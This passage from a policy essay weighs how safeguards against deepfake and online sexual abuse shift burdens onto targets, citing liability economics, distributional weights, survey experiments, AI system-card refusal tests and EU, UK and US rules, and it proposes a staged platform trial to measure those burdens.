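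The comparison also depends on adding up everyone's effort. Locking an account takes a minute, while a company might need 2,000 hours to build a better check. If five million women lock their accounts, they spend more than 83,000 hours in total, and they also lose readers.

Sometimes the target, or an institution acting for her, can avoid the harm more easily than anyone else. A school, for example, can take down a photo gallery in an afternoon. Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" principle may then favour leaving the burden with the school and its pupils, even though they did nothing wrong.

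#### Administrative burden

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) studies the work people have to do to get public benefits or exercise rights such as voting. It divides this burden into learning costs (finding out what exists and who qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, fees and waiting) and psychological costs (stress, stigma and loss of control). Although the book is about governments, a target who reports a fake image faces all three, because she has to work out which form applies, prove who she is and describe the image to a stranger.

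This research also covers people who never complete the process, whom Calabresi's comparison can easily miss. Suppose fakes of 1,000 women appear on a platform. Of these women, 600 learn they can request removal, 300 start the form, 150 finish it and 135 get the fake removed. The platform can truthfully report a 90% success rate, although it helped only 13.5% of the women who needed help.

Herd and Moynihan also argue that burdens often result from political choices and tend to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources. Some burdens have a good purpose, such as preventing fraud. An identity check on removal requests may be one of them, but the platform should have to show that the check stops enough false requests to justify discouraging valid ones.

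#### Paying for someone else's wrong

Another view is that a target shouldn't have to bear the burden of what someone else did to her, even if she could easily have prevented it. A thief owes his victim compensation even if a £5 lock would have stopped him. On this view, it may be sensible for a woman to make her photos private, but nobody should blame her or help her less if she doesn't.

The principle is clear about the perpetrator but helps less when nobody can find him. Someone innocent of the original act then has to bear the cost, whether the target, the platform, other users or taxpayers. A company that made money from the fake, or ignored an obvious way to prevent it, has a weaker claim to innocence than the others. If there is no such company, a public compensation fund would fit the principle better than making the target pay.

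Spier and Van Loo's economic approach can conflict with this principle. In one of their examples, some content causes 40 of harm to others, gives users 15 of benefit and earns the platform 30. The benefits total 45, so leaving the content up is efficient. They would set damages at the harm minus the users' benefit, or 25, which leaves the platform with 5. If the victim receives the whole 25, she is still 15 worse off, although society gains 5 overall. They do suggest that a higher standard of care may make sense for sexually explicit content.

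The way people assign fault can also shift the cost back to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving AI. Each judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. They divided it again after learning that an AI can't legally be at fault.

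The AI had received some of the blame in 97 of the judgments that passed the study's checks. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. By a stricter measure, which allows for everyone's share growing in proportion, this happened in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), and the victim's share grew in 13 of them.

One participant raised the victim's share of the fault from 10% to 25%, while the company's fell from 40% to 30%. For a loss of $100,000, that would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 under a rule that deducts her share. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

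The study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shifts may be people changing their minds. The cases were also accidents, not deliberate harassment. But one involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and the study's materials listed the woman's TikTok videos as a factor that made the cloning possible. Jurors could treat a woman's public photos similarly.

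#### When companies pay

One objection to moving the burden from targets to companies is that self-help tools, such as blocking, are fast and leave the target in control. This is a good reason to keep those tools, but not to make her protection depend on them.

Duties to prevent abuse also make platforms more powerful. A company with such a duty has to decide what counts as abuse, and may have to inspect more of what people upload. It may also remove too many lawful pictures, which critics fear will happen under the Take It Down Act. Spier and Van Loo propose reducing damages where content has social benefits, holding platforms liable only if they were careless, or requiring notice and an appeal before they remove a user. These rules would help, though each gives targets of abuse, users or courts more work.

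Companies can also pass liability on through higher prices or identity checks. Spier and Van Loo cite research on guns that shows how raising prices can backfire. If criminals will pay more for a gun than hunters will, a price that includes the cost of gun crime drives hunters away first. The same could happen with an image editor. Suppose it has 900 harmless users and 100 abusive ones, and a price rise drives away 450 harmless users and 10 abusive ones. The abusive share grows from 10% to about 17%. The cost of abuse per remaining user then rises, which may push the price up again. Blocking abusive edits avoids this problem better than charging everyone for the damage.

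Lawsuits are also an expensive way to transfer money. In studies that Spier and Van Loo cite, injured people received between 40 and 57 cents of each dollar defendants paid. A safety evaluation that credits targets with the full amount of a settlement would therefore greatly overstate their compensation.

Liability does not necessarily favour large companies either. One study linked it to a rise of about 20% in the number of small US corporations. Spier and Van Loo treat this as reassuring, but it might also mean businesses moved dangerous work into small firms with little money to pay victims. That would be a serious problem with nudify tools, whose operators can already hide behind small companies abroad.

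### Distributional weights

The two safeguards in the ledger have the same total, so choosing between them means deciding whether it matters who gains. Evaluators can make that decision explicit with distributional weights, multiplying each group's net benefit by a number before adding the results. With a weight of 2 for targets and 1 for everyone else, reporting scores 50 (2 × 30 − 5 − 5) and upload checks score 100 (2 × 80 − 20 − 40). If everyone else's weight stays at 1, upload checks score higher whenever the weight for targets is above 1, and reporting scores higher whenever it is below 1.

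Governments have used weights based on income, on the grounds that an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to judging public spending, has used this formula:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^1.3

Someone with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. The US government adopted similar guidance in 2023, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025.

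Income weights are poorly suited to harassment cases. A member of parliament may earn far more than the moderators who handle her reports, so the formula would give her burden less weight than theirs. The reason to give targets extra weight is that someone wronged them, but there is no formula for how much extra weight that justifies, so an evaluator who dislikes a result could change the weight to get a different one.

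Economists also object that weights can justify waste. Suppose a safeguard gives targets a benefit of 100 and costs companies 190. If targets have a weight of 2, their benefit counts as 200, and the safeguard appears to produce a gain of 10. But the companies could have paid the targets 150 directly, and both would have been better off. This objection is strong if the companies actually make the payment, but usually they don't, and money can't easily replace an abandoned career.

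An evaluator can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the one at which the answer changes. Suppose upload checks cost companies 60 instead of 40. The checks' unweighted total falls to 0, compared with 20 for reporting, and they score higher than reporting only if targets have a weight above 1.4. Readers can then judge whether sparing a target £1 of burden justifies placing £1.40 on somebody else. The ledger should still show the unweighted figures.

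### Asking the public how bad the harm is

An evaluator could instead ask the public how serious each harm is and use the answers to value the harm prevented. But people may judge the same harassment differently depending on where it happens.

*Context and the Perception of Harm* (Foresta, Tonei and Vecchi, 2026) reports an experiment with 602 British adults, run between September and November 2025. Each participant rated four short descriptions of sexual harassment by a stranger. The researchers randomly varied whether the harassment happened in the street or in a direct message, whether the victim was a man, a woman or a non-binary person, and whether the harassment involved sexual comments or something the victim saw.

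On average, participants rated online harassment 0.39 points less serious on a seven-point scale, or 6.7% of the average rating. They were 13.3% less willing to report it to someone in authority. They were also 12.3 percentage points less likely to choose prison as the punishment and 14.6 points more likely to choose a verbal warning.

Almost all of the difference came from the visual cases, where online ratings were about 12% lower for seriousness and 26% lower for willingness to report. For sexual comments, where the wording was nearly identical, the difference in seriousness was small and could have been due to chance.

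A difference in danger between the street and online cases weakens Foresta and colleagues' claim that people judge identical conduct less harshly online. In the visual case in the street, a stranger exposed himself, and in the online case, an anonymous user sent explicit pictures. A woman who meets the first man may fear that he will attack her, while she can close the second man's message. Foresta and colleagues acknowledge that these are the closest real equivalents rather than the same act, but participants who rated them differently may have been responding to the difference in danger.

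Having experienced harassment, or knowing someone who had, made no clear difference to the gap. Foresta and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shared belief that online harm is less serious, which information alone may not change. They also report a larger gap among men, though in their simpler analysis this difference was clear for anger but not for seriousness or willingness to report.

The experiment didn't include deepfakes. A fake can reach a target's family and colleagues, which an unwanted picture sent only to her doesn't, so people might judge it more harshly. But the results show how public ratings could change a decision. Suppose a safeguard averts £1,000 of harm and costs £900. If the evaluator reduces the harm by 12% because the public takes online images less seriously, its value falls to £880 and the safeguard no longer seems worthwhile. (A rating scale doesn't measure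 money, so a real evaluator would need another step to get from one to the other.)

A survey of only the people who are targeted would reach those who know the harm, but they can also rate it too low if caution has become a habit. An evaluation should therefore record what people did and lost, as well as how bad they say the harm was. It should also show whether the result changes when it uses targets' ratings instead of the public's.

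### What evaluations report now

AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. These cards commonly report how often the model refuses harmful requests, and many also report how often it refuses harmless ones, which is one kind of wrongful blocking. One test for this, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

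These tests count errors per prompt rather than per person. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless prompts, and each refusal is independent, a woman who pastes in 40 abusive messages one at a time to make a record for the police has a 33% chance of at least one refusal. The tests also don't show what happens to people outside the conversation. If a model refuses to undress a photo, the woman in it doesn't have to do anything, but if it makes the picture and offers a complaints form, she has to file the complaint. A system card could state whether each safeguard works without any action from the person shown.

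EU law goes further for platforms. Harlan and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk, which very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce. The European Commission has been investigating whether X did this properly before it introduced Grok. The Act also requires platforms to publish how long they typically take to act on reports, how accurate their automated moderation is, and how often they reverse decisions after complaints.

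Those figures cover some wrongful blocking and part of the wait. But platforms measure the wait from when they receive a report, so the figures leave out the hours a target spent finding the image. The Act doesn't specifically require platforms to publish how many times people had to report the same image or how many people gave up.

Ofcom's guidance on women and girls encourages companies to survey users, consult survivors and test how people could abuse a new feature. A company could use those surveys to measure the burden on users, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't appear to set a standard measure of the time or participation that targets of abuse lose.

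The US standards agency NIST published a generative AI profile in 2024, a voluntary guide to managing the technology's risks. The profile lists non-consensual intimate images of adults as one of those risks. It suggests that organisations assess effects on different groups and let affected people report problems, but it doesn't address how much work that reporting takes.

The profile could soon have more influence. Harlan and colleagues describe a bill that a US Senate committee approved in May 2026. It would require intelligence agencies to check AI models against the profile or a comparable framework, and to remove from national security systems any application without demonstrated safeguards against intimate image abuse. A developer could presumably pass by showing that its model refuses requests to help with such abuse, without measuring any burden on targets.

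None of these documents appears to require anything like a full count of the burdens that protections place on the people they protect. The easiest improvement would be for companies to add a few figures to the reports they already publish, such as the median number of reports filed per removed image, the share of people who abandon the form, and the number of identity documents collected.

### A test protocol

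A large platform could run a trial of a new safeguard, such as upload checks for known fakes. Outside researchers should publish their analysis plan before the trial begins and run the analysis themselves.

The researchers choose one main measure of participation in advance, such as the number of weeks in which a person posts publicly at least once. Total posts would be a worse measure because a few very active users could hide the departure of many others. Choosing in advance stops the platform from trying ten measures and publishing the one that improved.

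Researchers should recruit participants before the change and get their permission to contact them outside the platform. The sample should include people who have reported abuse, people in exposed jobs such as journalism and politics, newcomers, and some people who have already stopped posting.

The platform can stagger the rollout by dividing its communities or regions into, say, four groups and introducing the safeguard to one group every eight weeks, in random order. Researchers can then compare groups that have it with groups still waiting. The waiting groups keep all their existing protections, and if the benefit becomes clear early, everyone gets the safeguard immediately. Delaying a safeguard that already has strong evidence behind it would be hard to justify.

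Harassers may move to communities that are still waiting for the safeguard. Abuse would then fall in one group and rise in the other, which would make the safeguard look better than it is. The researchers should therefore also check whether total abuse falls, and look for the same fakes on a few other sites.

Researchers should count abuse independently of reports, because a simpler reporting form may double the number of reports without any increase in abuse. Reviewers should check a random sample of posts and messages that participants have agreed to share, and researchers should use a survey to ask about abuse elsewhere. The researchers can then calculate incidents per 1,000 posts and per 1,000 people.

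To measure the burden on people, the platform can log how long they spend on its forms, how often they report the same image and what documents they provide. People can use a short weekly diary to record searching, saving evidence and talking to the police. The platform also records its own costs and the lawful posts it blocked.

Researchers should publish results by group, at a minimum separating women from men, people who have been targeted before from those who haven't, and newcomers from established users. They should also report results by language and dialect, since filters make more mistakes in some than in others. Because this personal information is sensitive, sharing it should be optional for participants, and researchers shouldn't publish results for very small groups.

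Three and twelve months after people leave, the researchers ask them whether they left because of abuse, the safeguard, official advice or something unrelated. If 100 people leave, 60 reply and 15 of those blame the safeguard, the true number could be anywhere from 15 to 55. The report should give that range instead of assuming that the 40 who didn't reply resemble those who did.

The platform should set the criteria for passing in advance. For example, the safeguard might pass only if abuse falls both per post and per person, participation among targets falls by no more than 2%, and the typical target spends no more time on safety work than before. A safeguard that fails one condition may still be worth keeping, but the platform would have to explain why.

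Only large platforms could run the whole protocol. If 5% of targets would normally stop posting during the trial and the safeguard reduced this to 4%, a simple comparison would need about 6,700 targets in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomises whole communities would need more. Smaller services could pool their results or measure only the burden, since detecting a fall in reporting time from five hours to one takes a much smaller sample.

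Some of the protocol would also work for official advice. A government that plans to tell schools to remove pupils' photos could send the advice to 200 schools in random order over a year and count how many girls and boys remain recognisable on each school's website. The count could show fairly quickly whether girls disappear from the websites first. Blackmail is probably too rare for a trial of that size to show whether the advice prevents it.
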